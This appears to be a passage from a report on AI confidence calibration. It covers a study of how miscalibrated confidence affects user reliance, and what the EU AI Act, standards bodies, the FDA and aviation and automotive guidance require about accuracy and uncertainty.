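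*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that badly calibrated confidence led people to rely on the model in the wrong cases and made their decisions worse. Participants also found the miscalibration hard to notice. In a second experiment, telling participants how well calibrated the model was helped them recognise the problem, but they then trusted the model too little, and their decisions did not improve.

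Although these experiments weaken the case for simply showing users more numbers, they support measuring calibration before release, because people who rely on a model's confidence scores are unlikely to discover the faults in them. The report is most useful to the engineer or hospital that can recalibrate the model, change the threshold or restrict its use. If the system automatically defers all cases with confidence below 0.95, nobody has to interpret the score, so the objection does not apply.

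When a system defers a case, a person still has to make the decision. If the doctor can see the model's answer, a wrong suggestion with a confidence of 0.90 may influence the diagnosis even though the system has flagged the case. A hospital could test this by comparing the diagnoses of doctors who see the suggestion with those of doctors who do not.

### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act places its main design requirements on systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare in the instructions the level of accuracy and the metrics they used. The article does not prescribe a metric or a minimum, but it asks the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and other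 measures of performance.

The European Commission's *Article 13* is more specific about changing conditions. It requires the instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy and, where applicable, to help the organisation using the system interpret its output. If fog reduces a classifier's accuracy from 92 to 70 per cent while its confidence stays at 0.97, the provider would have to name fog as such a circumstance. The text does not explicitly require the provider to report that confidence stayed the same.

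The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can oversee the system. Among other things, they must be able to interpret its output correctly, override it and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much. A confidence of 0.97 is difficult to interpret correctly without knowing whether it is justified, so Articles 13 and 14 together arguably call for calibration figures when a system displays its confidence. But none of the three articles mentions calibration, and a provider could read them differently.

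These requirements do not yet apply because an amending law postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission now says the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products that other EU laws regulate.

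Technical standards could specify what a provider has to measure. A system that conforms to an official European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the standards bodies missed two deadlines, and by October 2026 only one standard was available for high-risk systems, on quality management. In a non-binding guide, AESIA, Spain's agency for supervising AI, points to a draft standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. Calibration measures would fit naturally in that draft.

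The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes non-binding guidance on how medical device manufacturers can meet the law. Its final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer describe planned changes to an AI device in advance, so that it need not submit each one separately. In principle, such a plan could include recalibrating the device for a new scanner.

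In January 2025, the FDA published a broader draft on how to evaluate AI devices and maintain them over their lifetime. In it, the agency asks for performance results with confidence intervals. These intervals describe how precisely a study measured accuracy, not whether the device's confidence in one patient's diagnosis is justified. In early 2026, the final version was on the FDA's B-list of documents it plans to publish as resources permit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027. In August, the FDA (2026) had also issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, in which it seeks comments on evaluation and monitoring but sets no requirements.

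Articles 13 to 15 of the AI Act do not apply directly to cars and civil aircraft, which have their own rules, but the Commission must take those articles into account when it writes AI rules under the EU's vehicle and aviation laws. For road vehicles, the international standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without an equipment fault, for example when a perception system misjudges a scene. Under the standard, manufacturers should look for conditions that trigger such failures, which could include fog or an unfamiliar type of vehicle.

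Aviation guidance comes closest to a direct request for uncertainty estimates. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to design systems that can indicate how reliable an output is, based on either measurements or quantified uncertainty. The paper is not binding, and such an indication helps a pilot only if someone has checked that it remains accurate in unfamiliar conditions.
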